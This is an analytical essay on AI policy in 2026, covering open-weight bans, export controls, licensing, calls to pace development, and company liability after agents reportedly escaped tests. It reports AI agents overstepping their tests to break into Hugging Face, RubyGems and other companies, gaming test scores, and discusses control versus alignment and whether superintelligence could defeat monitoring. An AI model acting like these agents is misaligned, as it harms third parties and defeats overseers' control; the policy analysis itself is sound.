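The best argument for waiting to release a model's weights is that a release is irreversible, while a legislature can repeal a mistaken ban. If a company finds a dangerous flaw in a chatbot whose weights it has kept private, it can fix the flaw for every user at once or withdraw the product. If it has published the weights, people keep their copies and can retrain them to remove the safeguards.

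This argument supports delaying the release of a model's weights better than it supports a permanent ban. A developer could offer a new model through its own service for several months, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens. The trial would catch some dangers, though not those that appear only after someone has altered the model, and outside researchers would eventually get a copy. Narayanan and Kapoor value that access highly because when only a few companies have the best models, only their employees can study them closely.

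A permanent ban would also have to be effective against foreign developers. If the United States prohibited American companies from publishing weights, anyone, including criminals, could still download a Chinese model. The government would then have to block those downloads. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would eventually have to restrict even paid access to capable models through their developers' servers.

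Few prominent organizations openly defend such a ban. Anthropic, which opponents often suspect of wanting one, stated in the summer of 2026 that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to Willison. It did ask for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. Such a crackdown would also limit the spread of AI, but it would apply to the companies doing the copying. By Narayanan and Kapoor's standards, that is easier to justify than forbidding a university to publish a model it built.

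### Concentration and leaks

The comparison with Windows worms is weaker than it looks. Those worms spread partly because millions of Windows users had not installed Microsoft's patches. A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can protect every customer immediately with one fix, while people running an open model have to update their own copies.

But a customer of a closed model depends on the company and on the government that regulates it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks in 2026 while the company complied with export controls. A bank that had built its fraud detection on either model would have needed a replacement immediately, while a bank running an open model on its own computers would have been unaffected.

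Narayanan and Kapoor also apply the word "nonproliferation" to how companies design their products. Their examples include removing dangerous knowledge from a model, preventing customers from adapting it, and giving a chatbot the user's search history so that it can judge whether a question is malicious. They argue that such measures give AI systems more access and autonomy, which makes the loss of control they are supposed to prevent more likely. This is a good criticism of sharing search histories, but it doesn't apply to removing knowledge, which makes a model less capable without giving it more access or autonomy.

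Narayanan and Kapoor compare nonproliferation to a dam, because a leak does more damage when nobody has prepared for one. But a government can restrict access to AI and also prepare for leaks, and there is little evidence that restrictions have crowded out other defenses. The United States neglected the security of its schools and hospitals while it had almost no limits on who could build or publish a model. The danger Narayanan and Kapoor describe is political, since officials who have restricted an AI company can claim to have dealt with the problem, which makes it harder to find money for hospital security.

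### Thompson's objection

The debate about restrictions took its present form in May 2026, when Thompson published his essay. He called the original normal technology essay one of the "best and wisest" things he had read about AI. He accepted its economics, noting that three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and pay were rising for radiologists, whose jobs had recently seemed at risk. He also thought it normal for a technology to create monopolies and to go through a chaotic early period before regulators impose order, as meatpacking and coal mining did. He thought it equally normal for a technology to start contests between attack and defense that settle into a balance.

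Thompson then asked what would follow if the normal technology view were wrong. Cars changed the world, he wrote, but they did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses, whereas an AI that builds a better AI might do something comparable. He also pointed to risks in hacking and biology, and to abilities that surprise even a model's developers. He concluded that AI is abnormal in this respect and that the abnormal view "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" against products too dangerous to sell.

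Thompson is right that the economic record can't settle whether AI is dangerous. Economic growth could stay average even if a model could break into a hospital's computers. His historical examples also support his side more than they first appear to. Regulators made mines and slaughterhouses safer only after many workers had died, and waiting for deaths would be a poor way to learn about the danger of an engineered virus.

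It is less clear that models' surprising abilities justify restricting what companies may sell. If developers can't predict what a model will be able to do, officials will find it hard to write the conditions for a license. But unpredictability is a reason to test models before release and to maintain general defenses, such as backups and stockpiles, which are useful against attacks that nobody has foreseen.

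### The three marks of an extraordinary intervention

Thompson didn't define "extraordinary", so Narayanan and Kapoor did in their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe a spectrum, and three features move a policy toward its extreme end:

- Precaution: the policy restricts people because of harm that officials expect, before anyone has demonstrated it. The policy is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive one, such as better defenses, could deal with the same risk.
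- Burden on people who are not responsible: the policy limits what a company may release because a criminal could misuse it. The public also loses a tool that is mostly useful.
- Bypassing normal lawmaking: the policy relies on emergency declarations, executive orders or other unilateral powers, and so escapes the procedures that make restrictions on liberty accountable to voters.

A policy doesn't need all three to count as extraordinary.

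Narayanan and Kapoor place two measures on this spectrum. They call voluntary testing before release "relatively low" and chip export controls "a modest intervention". They oppose licenses and limits on open weights but do not place them on the spectrum, and their essay does not discuss a general slowdown. The table applies their criteria to all five measures.

| Measure | Precaution | Burden on people not responsible | Bypassing normal lawmaking |
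|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing before release | Yes, but a company can decline | Small: some cost and delay | Yes, if the president arranges it alone |
| Chip export controls | Yes | Chipmakers and foreign buyers | Partly: agencies choose the limits under existing law |
| Licenses for frontier models | Yes | Developers and their customers | No, if Congress enacts them |
| Ban on open weights | Yes | Developers, researchers and everyone who runs the models | No, if Congress enacts it |
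| Mandatory slowdown | Less so if it responds to a demonstrated failure | Careful developers and the public | No, if Congress enacts it |

Chip controls have all three features to some degree, yet Narayanan and Kapoor consider them modest because countries routinely restrict exports of sensitive goods. That is sensible, but it means they also consider how familiar a policy is, and presumably how much freedom it takes away. Counting features alone would make a ban on open weights that Congress had debated for a year look milder than an agency's minor change to the export rules.

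Narayanan and Kapoor think chip controls can help a country keep its lead but do much less to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. American policy on these controls has changed direction twice. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a framework that would have required licenses to export high-end chips, and even model weights, to most of the world. The Trump administration withdrew it, and in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China under license. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, sales to China may not exceed half of sales to American customers, sellers must check that the buyer is not military, and the US government takes 25 percent of the price. Brookings argues that the loosening may be right if superintelligence isn't imminent. Someone who thinks it is imminent would draw the opposite conclusion, so chip controls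 are not a no-regret policy.

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how a modest policy tool can have drastic effects. Export rules that normally apply to hardware shipments cut off all users of both models. Soon afterwards, according to Fortune, OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers because officials had found capabilities like those that led to the action against Anthropic. The executive branch acted on expected harm, and much of the burden fell on customers who had done nothing wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned two months earlier that nonproliferation would lead to this kind of escalation. However, access to Anthropic's models returned within weeks.

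Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the most developed case for something close to licensing in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He says transparency laws were the right policy while the risks were vague but are no longer enough. He wants the government to treat frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. A qualified outsider would have to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, with safeguards against political favoritism.

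Narayanan and Kapoor challenge people who want strong intervention to say where they would stop, such as whether they would ban open weights, require approval for every release, or restrict the movement of researchers between countries. Amodei's four dangers are a partial answer, but he adds that AI may soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" and that more aggressive rules might then be necessary. Narayanan and Kapoor predict this growth in demands. It would be less worrying if each increase needed a new vote in Congress.

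Aviation regulators have also investigated crashes for generations and know a good deal about why aircraft fail, an advantage AI regulators lack. Krueger, who wants much stricter rules than Amodei, thinks AI safety testing is so immature that it provides false assurance. If he is right, a licensing agency could impose heavy costs on every developer and still approve a dangerous model.

A mandatory slowdown is the hardest of the five measures to judge because the answer depends on the danger it is meant to address. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their criteria in an argument about misuse, for example by terrorists, in which the developers are bystanders. The same criteria are much more favorable to restraining developers when the danger is loss of control. If agents escape during a test and attack other organizations, the developer is responsible, and since the Hugging Face breach this harm is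 no longer hypothetical. However, a slowdown for the whole industry would also bind companies that had been careful.

### Nuclear weapons and encryption

Narayanan and Kapoor use nuclear weapons to show how much effort extraordinary intervention takes. Keeping these weapons scarce has required a treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation. They concede that the limits were at least somewhat enforceable, because a bomb depends on enriched uranium. They add that governments built this system once, but AI won't be the last powerful digital technology, so powers created to control AI might keep growing as new technologies arrive.

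This account leaves out how well the policy worked. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Someone who thinks AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons could reasonably accept similar drawbacks for a similar result.

Controls on models would probably work less well than nuclear controls, though. The owner of stolen uranium may notice that it is missing, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place and can make as many more copies as he likes. Controls on chips are more like nuclear controls, since chips are physical objects made in a few factories. But enriched uranium has few customers, while businesses everywhere want advanced chips for harmless purposes, so inspectors would have many more buyers to watch.

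The skeptics' other main precedent is encryption. In the 1990s the US government limited exports of encryption software, proposed that officials always have a way to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters printed the source code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. But the policy did lasting damage, because companies had built deliberately weak encryption for export, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using it.

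Encryption is a good precedent for how hard it is to contain software and how much harm comes from weakening a tool that defenders need, but it is a poor guide to how much harm open access can do. Encryption mainly protects its users, and the worst result of making it freely available was that criminals could hide their messages, whereas an AI agent can carry out an attack itself. Access to large models is also slightly easier for governments to restrict, because the weights are much larger than encryption code and running them well takes expensive hardware.

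The historical examples Narayanan and Kapoor cite cast some doubt on their fear that restrictions only accumulate. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. As with encryption, the government ended up with less power than it first sought. But Narayanan and Kapoor also mention dynamite, whose wide use by terrorists after its invention contributed to a lasting expansion of FBI surveillance.

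Free speech may explain part of the difference, since a ban on publishing code or instructions faces a constitutional challenge that surveillance of dynamite users did not. Mattila makes the same objection to Krueger's plans, arguing that AI systems are ultimately code and that controlling them would violate at least the spirit of the First Amendment.

### The calls to pace development

Access restrictions limit who can have a powerful model. In 2026, a growing number of people in the AI industry asked for a way to limit how quickly anyone builds the next one.

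A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute calling for a prohibition on superintelligence gathered more than 50,000 signatures, the Center for AI Safety reported. In June 2026, a proposal also came from inside the industry, when two senior figures at Anthropic said leading laboratories should have a way to slow down or pause together. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), they wanted each laboratory to be able to verify that its rivals around the world had really slowed, so that a bad actor couldn't use the agreement to get ahead in secret.

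*Pacing the Frontier*, the letter from AI company employees, followed on July 28. It had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and later more than 1,300. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz endorsed the request and stressed this distinction in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The letter is close to what Winter and Bullock recommend, since it would build the capacity to act and postpone the decision about whether to slow down.

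The signers acknowledged that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). However much the leading companies slow down, they can't gain more time than their lead without falling behind. If they are six months ahead and cut their speed by half while everyone else continues at full speed, the others catch up after a year. The leaders are then six months behind where they would have been, so the world has gained six months. If the leaders stop completely, the others catch up after six months, and the gain is again six months.

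Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. With a lead of six months, that is possible only if the pursuers slow down too. Some might do so automatically, because a company that learns by copying the leaders has less to copy when they slow. To hold pursuers back, Amodei also supports limits on sending advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorized distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. His kind of pacing therefore depends on nonproliferation and has the weaknesses that Narayanan and Kapoor see in that approach.

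Amodei said he wrote the essay in September because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly by helping to build its successors, and because of the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks the pause some people demanded in 2023 would have been pointless, since models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. He thinks researchers now have systems worth studying and could use the time a pause would give them.

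He asks governments to require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic had agreed to do. He also asks them to help companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support, probably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Finally, he asks them to try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance. He says pacing does not mean halting the training of models.

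In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the competitors set the pace. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive proposed a slowdown, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreed slowdown could preserve the leading company's advantage, whatever that company's motives. Narayanan and Kapoor have the same concern about concentration with licenses, but it applies much less to rules that a legislature writes and enforces.

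Narayanan and Kapoor's objection in 2025 was more basic. They thought the speed of laboratory progress mattered little because AI's benefits and risks came mainly from deployment. After the Hugging Face attack, they proposed their own form of pacing, through standards for how AI companies operate.

### What had followed by December 2026

Washington did not adopt a slowdown. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus three days after Amodei's essay appeared, with President Trump still opposed to regulation. The White House accord later that month was voluntary. The administration also agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents. This is a small step toward the communication an international agreement would need, but it does not slow AI development.

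The strictest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Some reckless violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Both versions are in committee.

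The bill has practical problems even for someone who wants a pause. Its threshold is the same as Europe's, so a model like DeepSeek-V3 would not be covered unless the new department lowered the limit. Developers also could not modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause, which, read literally, might stop a company from retraining a model to remove a dangerous flaw. And because the pause would last until the department was ready, a hostile or disorganized administration could extend it for years by not staffing the department.

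The FRONTIER Act would restrict much less. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that it has 11 cosponsors from both parties. Besides providing for audits and incident reports, the bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Congress would define this strong power in advance and tie it to a particular danger, so by Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria it is less extraordinary than the improvised use of export rules against Fable 5. A separate proposal would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

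In November, Amodei (2026) outlined his own legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the whole frontier. He still calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate". Safety advocates thus disagree about whether careful companies can make the risk acceptable or governments must stop them.

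Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and will take over in January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before a model's release. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on December 4 that lawmakers had no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain or whether it should override state laws. In a September poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. A new group called Irreplaceable had just begun a campaign to halt all frontier development, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director argues that a halt would give a slow Congress time to write good laws. Narayanan and Kapoor also complain that government is slow, but they oppose this kind of intervention.

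Crowell & Moring expects that Congress could act on new chip export limits before the new members arrive. In early December, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive over fears that more powerful chips could reach Beijing. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures against data centers in November, which could slow the growth of computing power whether or not anyone considers the models dangerous.

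## Company responsibility after AI agents escaped their tests

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the calls to pace AI development in a September 2026 essay for AI as Normal Technology, written after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They recommend making AI companies liable for what their agents do, investing more in control, and setting standards for how the companies govern themselves. They also concede that they got some things wrong in 2025.

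### What the authors concede

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor relied heavily on companies' self-interest. They expected poorly controlled AI to be "too error prone to make business sense" and wanted regulation where self-interest wasn't enough. Self-driving cars were one of their main examples. Waymo, which reportedly had a strong safety culture, took the lead, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its license and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety.

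This example is a poor guide to what companies do in their internal tests. A car crash is public and makes customers doubt the product, but an agent that breaks into a stranger's servers during a test may never affect a customer. The 2025 essay described this problem in other industries, where meatpackers and mine owners neglected safety while other people bore the consequences, until regulation made the companies bear them. Narayanan and Kapoor now say they were too confident that AI companies would take basic control precautions.

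They also admit that they paid too little attention to the risks of developing and testing AI, as opposed to deploying it widely. In 2025 they expected faulty systems to fail early, before anyone trusted them with something important. OpenAI's agents did fail early, but by attacking another company, which shows that testing can't safely weed out dangerous systems unless the tests themselves are safe.

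Another prediction from 2025 looks doubtful. Narayanan and Kapoor discussed a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling one area to collect points instead of finishing the race. They thought that in open-ended situations, agents that pursue a score this way would be more ineffective than dangerous. But an agent can fail at the job its developer gave it and still be dangerous to others. The New Indian Express' *Questions we aren't asking of AI* (2026), an opinion article, compares the Hugging Face agents to the boat-racing program because they too found an unintended way to do well on a test. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 separate actions by the attackers.

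Narayanan and Kapoor say they underplayed "jaggedness", the tendency of AI to be much better at some tasks than at others that seem no harder. This led them to underestimate how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. An agent that can't reliably book a flight might still be very good at breaking into servers, so the slow spread of AI through ordinary businesses does little to protect those servers.

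Despite these substantial concessions, Narayanan and Kapoor still don't accept the safety view. They reject the assumption that an agent outside its developer's control is inherently catastrophic. They prefer to ask what such an agent could do and to build defenses against each specific danger. They consider hacking urgent because agents can do it on their own, and they also want defenses against biological risks and risks from military AI.

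### Misaligned agents or careless companies

Safety advocates who see the attack as an alignment failure expect alignment to get harder as agents learn to reason covertly, and incidents to do more damage as agents become more capable. Many cybersecurity practitioners blame the companies instead. Hindustan Times' *Preventing a Jurassic Park moment for AI* does too, calling the real danger "corporate recklessness" and objecting to talk of machines "escaping".

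Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the security practitioners that existing control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they disagree that companies only need to apply 30-year-old security methods to AI. More capable agents will require better control methods, some of which don't exist yet. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that control did not look especially hard. They are now only "cautiously optimistic" that it can keep up with AI's capabilities, provided that companies and governments make the right investments.

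If OpenAI neglected a precaution that other experts already knew about, a victim has a good argument in court that the company was careless. But carelessness will be much harder to prove when a future agent defeats the best safeguards anyone has.

### What a victim would have to prove

Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to clarify that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. English law shifted from blaming machines to blaming their owners in the 1840s. For centuries, juries could declare that an object had caused a death, and its owner then had to forfeit it. According to The New Indian Express, a jury did this with a locomotive in 1841, valuing it at £1,000. Parliament abolished the practice five years later and gave the families of people killed in such accidents a right to sue.

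The most likely claim against an AI company today is negligence. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports on a discussion in Washington of the four things a claimant generally has to prove. Applied to the Hugging Face attack, they would be:

1. Duty of care. OpenAI had a legal duty to take reasonable care to avoid harming others. It was testing agents' hacking ability, so the danger to other people's computers was fairly obvious.
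2. Failure to take reasonable precautions. The claimant could point to the warnings OpenAI received in May and June and to its decision to continue the test.
3. A legally recognized injury. Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion and secure its systems. American courts often limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, however, so this might be harder to establish than it sounds.
4. Causation. The claimant must show that the missing precautions led to the injury. OpenAI has admitted that its agents were responsible, which would help a great deal.

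An AI company can't defend itself just by saying that its competitors were equally careless. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which an American court faulted a tugboat's owner for not having a working radio receiver on board, although going without one was common practice. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. The judge, Learned Hand, later turned this kind of comparison into a formula, under which a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the loss it would prevent times the size of that loss.

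Suppose that safeguards costing $2 million would reduce the chance of a $50 million attack from 10 percent to 1 percent. They would prevent an expected loss of 0.09 × $50 million, or $4.5 million, so a company that saved the $2 million would be negligent even if no competitor had bought the safeguards either. (The numbers are invented, and courts seldom have figures this precise.)

A California law, AB 316, prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself in a civil case by arguing that the system acted autonomously, according to Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*. The company can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the victim was partly to blame. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the attack was unforeseeable, given its internal warnings. It might do better by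 arguing that Hugging Face was partly to blame, since The New Indian Express reports that Hugging Face's alarms detected the intrusion but ranked it too low.

Criminal law is less useful. The main federal hacking statute covers people who access a computer intentionally or knowingly without permission, and nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The Common Dreams article argues that executives who faced prison would quickly install better safeguards, and it calls for Congress to amend the law where it is inadequate. The Washington panelists warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. Some criminal statutes require only recklessness, though, and a company that ignores repeated warnings might meet that standard.

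Product liability might also apply, depending on whether AI counts as a product. In the lawsuit over the 14-year-old chatbot user's death, a federal judge allowed claims about the app's design to proceed in 2025, but the case settled without a ruling on liability. Even clear product liability rules might not help the victims of an internal test, since OpenAI said it never planned to release the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.

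### When several parties share control

OpenAI both built and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so there is little doubt about which company to sue. In most future cases, that will be harder to decide. Suppose an online shop uses a model from an AI developer to run a sales agent, and the agent hires other agents, one of which steals a customer's data. The developer, the shop and whoever built the other agents could all blame one another.

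Mint's column *Agentic AI can run amok* argues that it would be "patently unfair" to make the developer pay in such cases, because the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee everything customers will do with it. The column would hold the business that deploys the agent responsible, and it calls for records of who deployed which agents. This is fair when the business has given its agent far too much access, but less fair when the model has a dangerous flaw that the developer knew about and the business could not have found. A better rule would assign responsibility to whoever could have prevented the harm at reasonable cost, but courts would need detailed records to apply it.

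Those records may be hard to interpret. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes a person giving a task to one agent, which divides it among thousands of others. No human can then easily reconstruct who or what made each decision. He and two colleagues propose treating AI systems somewhat as medieval English law treated animals, in Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* The law would classify each system by how dangerous it is and whether someone can answer for it. A city's unreliable chatbot would be like a small pet dog, whose owner must pay for any damage. A system that ranks emergency patients would be like a dangerous dog, which has an accountable owner but needs closer regulation.

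The animal comparison suggests a stricter rule than negligence. A legislature could impose strict liability, making companies pay whenever their agents break into someone else's system, however careful the companies were. Victims would not have to show which precaution was missing, which helps greatly when only the company has the records. Companies would also have a reason to look for new precautions, while under a negligence rule they can stop once they meet the accepted standard. But strict liability might deter useful tests, since even careful developers would pay for every failure. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that companies should be liable for their agents is compatible with either rule.

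Neither rule helps a victim who doesn't know whom to sue. RubyGems didn't learn of OpenAI's role in the attack on its service until about four months after it happened. Liability therefore depends on incident reports and on protections for outside researchers, which both camps support.

### Why liability may fail for catastrophic harm

A lawsuit can make a company pay only what it has. Suppose an AI company could spend $300 million on precautions that would reduce the chance of a $500 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected benefit to society is 0.001 × $500 billion, or $500 million, so the precautions are worth buying. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $100 billion, its expected saving is only $100 million. A company that considered only its legal liability would not spend the money. The gap between society's benefit and the company's saving grows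 with the size of the disaster, and a large enough disaster might leave no functioning court to hear a lawsuit.

Kierans and colleagues find the same problem in nuclear power, where an accident could do more damage than the industry could pay for. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability at the maximum insurance available. Victims can get compensation quickly, but the cap doesn't limit the damage an accident can do. Keith reports that the Washington panel discussed mandatory insurance for AI modeled on the Act.

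Insurance would help the victims of a disaster if insurers could afford the claims. It might also help prevent one, because an insurer can charge a company with poor safeguards more or refuse to cover it. But a cap on liability weakens the company's own incentive to prevent a disaster. If the law in the example limited liability to $20 billion, the company's expected saving would fall from $100 million to $20 million. Insurers would also have trouble setting a price, since there is no long record of AI disasters. They would have to rely on the same uncertain probabilities that Narayanan and Kapoor don't want governments to base policy on.

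Kierans and colleagues would also hold AI companies responsible for some harm that others do with their systems, just as nuclear operators are responsible when poor security lets someone else cause harm. This is reasonable if thieves take a dangerous model that a company stored carelessly, but harder to justify if a criminal misuses a useful model that a university published. Narayanan and Kapoor object to burdening people for misuse they aren't responsible for. Fear of unlimited damages could also keep open-weight models off the market as effectively as a ban.

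Liability works best for incidents about the size of the Hugging Face attack, where a victim can identify the company and the company can pay. If liability makes companies more careful, it may also prevent some larger disasters, but only those that precautions against smaller incidents would stop.

### Standards for how companies run themselves

Narayanan and Kapoor think existing norms of organizational governance would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Even without further progress in AI research, a governance standard could require a named person outside the team running a test to review warnings like OpenAI's June alert. That person would have the authority to stop the test and would have to record the reasons for continuing it.

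Narayanan and Kapoor present organizational change as one of three areas for investment in AI control. The other two are research into controlling more capable agents and turning existing research and known methods into tools that companies can use. The organizational changes are meant to ensure that people adopt those tools. Narayanan and Kapoor also think control should become a job of its own and part of everyone else's job, as cybersecurity has. In 2025 they predicted that a growing share of human work would consist of controlling AI, mainly because businesses would find it profitable. They now see a role for policy in getting AI companies to do this work themselves.

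They also want governance standards to be a key way of controlling the pace of frontier AI development, by ending the "move fast and break things" attitude at AI companies. If a company had to meet a standard before testing a more powerful model, one that had neglected its safeguards would have to wait, while a well-prepared competitor could go ahead. This would answer much of the objection that an industry-wide slowdown punishes careful companies.

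Officials could also enforce the standards without measuring how fast AI is advancing, for example by checking whether a company reviewed an alert. In Schneider, Lambert and Sun's *ModelTalk* (2026), a podcast discussion of Amodei's call for a slowdown, Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier. If he is right, a limit on the rate of progress would be very hard to enforce. However, the standards would not guarantee a slower pace for people who want time to prepare for superintelligence, because if every company met them quickly, all of them could continue at full speed.

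Standards can also become a formality. Researchers cited by Kierans and colleagues found that nuclear governance in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Companies followed the formal procedures, but important safety problems persisted. Kierans and colleagues therefore want AI companies to document how they deal with emerging risks and why they accept trade-offs. A written explanation of OpenAI's response to the June alert would let an auditor judge whether continuing was sensible, whereas a checklist could show only that someone had reviewed the alert.

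Kierans and colleagues argue that even a voluntary framework, such as the one the National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes for AI risk, can already count in a negligence case, because American courts ask whether a company's practice was reasonable. Good records could then help a company that was careful, but they could also reveal carelessness. Governance standards and liability are therefore more useful together than apart, although a standard that AI companies wrote for themselves could give them an easy defense.

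### Whether an extra dollar should go to control or alignment

The two camps agree in their joint statement in Asterisk that alignment is unsolved and that control is also necessary. They disagree about where additional money should go. Narayanan and Kapoor think spending it on control would accomplish more, because companies have so far given alignment by far the most attention and investment while neglecting control methods they already had.

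A simple model shows what this claim depends on. Let a be the chance that an agent attempts something seriously harmful, and f the chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. The risk is a × f. If a is 10 percent and f is 50 percent, the risk is 5 percent. Suppose a company could spend its money either on known safeguards that reduce f to 25 percent or on alignment research that reduces a to 8 percent. The safeguards would lower the risk to 2.5 percent, and the research only to 4 percent.

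If the agents are so capable that safeguards always fail, f is 100 percent and spending on control doesn't reduce the risk. Alignment research still lowers it from 10 percent to 8 percent. The *AI 2027* team expects something like this as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

In its reply to the 2025 essay, the AI Futures Project calls control an important part of a safety plan, especially while AI is near human level. Even a mediocre control system can provide time to find something better, as one does in the *AI 2027* scenario. But the team would rather not have a superintelligent enemy at all. It compares relying on control against one to relying on ordinary computer security against the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Good passwords stop common criminals, but a determined intelligence agency will find another way in, which is why spy agencies worry about their employees'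 loyalty as well as their computers.

The comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is possible in the form the team expects. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it is. In 2025 they argued that AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people using AI, which would make it much easier to control. The dispute over money is therefore largely the older dispute about how capable AI will become relative to the people supervising it.

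The agents' behavior in the Hugging Face attack shows that alignment had failed. But the attack reveals little about whether good control can hold a capable agent, because OpenAI hadn't used safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor think would have worked. A more informative test would be whether well-controlled agents still escape as they become more capable. If they escaped more and more often despite serious spending on control, that would be strong evidence for the *AI 2027* team's position.

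Installing known safeguards to control agents helps immediately, while alignment research may take years. Someone who expects superhuman AI soon can't wait for control to fail before funding that research. But control is the better use of the next dollar for protection against the agents of 2026, even judging by much of what the *AI 2027* team says. Neither approach helps much against criminals who direct an agent to attack, so Narayanan and Kapoor still want stronger defenses in hospitals, banks and other likely targets.

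### Do the incidents support continuity?

Narayanan and Kapoor think the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis", the idea that AI's dangers become visible gradually enough for people to respond. The misbehavior became widely known while the agents were still far from doing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces, as the "oai" labels on the RubyGems uploads showed. The public reacted fiercely, and Narayanan and Kapoor credit safety advocates with keeping pressure on companies.

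*What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?* (Hanania, 2026) is similarly optimistic. It compares most of the worrying incidents to crash tests of cars without seatbelts or airbags, which would damage many dummies but reveal little about the cars people drive. The comparison is fair for tests in which developers deliberately remove safeguards, but OpenAI's agents affected other people's property, which a crash test on a closed track does not.

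There is good evidence that warning signs came before serious harm, but less evidence that people noticed them in time. OpenAI's staff continued after the June alert, and the Medicare breach became public about three months after it happened. When only the company can see a warning, nobody else has time to prepare. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* cites the RubyGems and Medicare cases as examples of the risk of underreporting, which European law may not prevent either.

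The record is also biased toward clumsy agents, because an agent that hid its traces well would not be in it. Companies can partly correct for this by searching old records, though they will find only what they can recognize. According to The New Indian Express, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which its models had broken into real companies, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, ten million runs would produce more than 200 break-ins.

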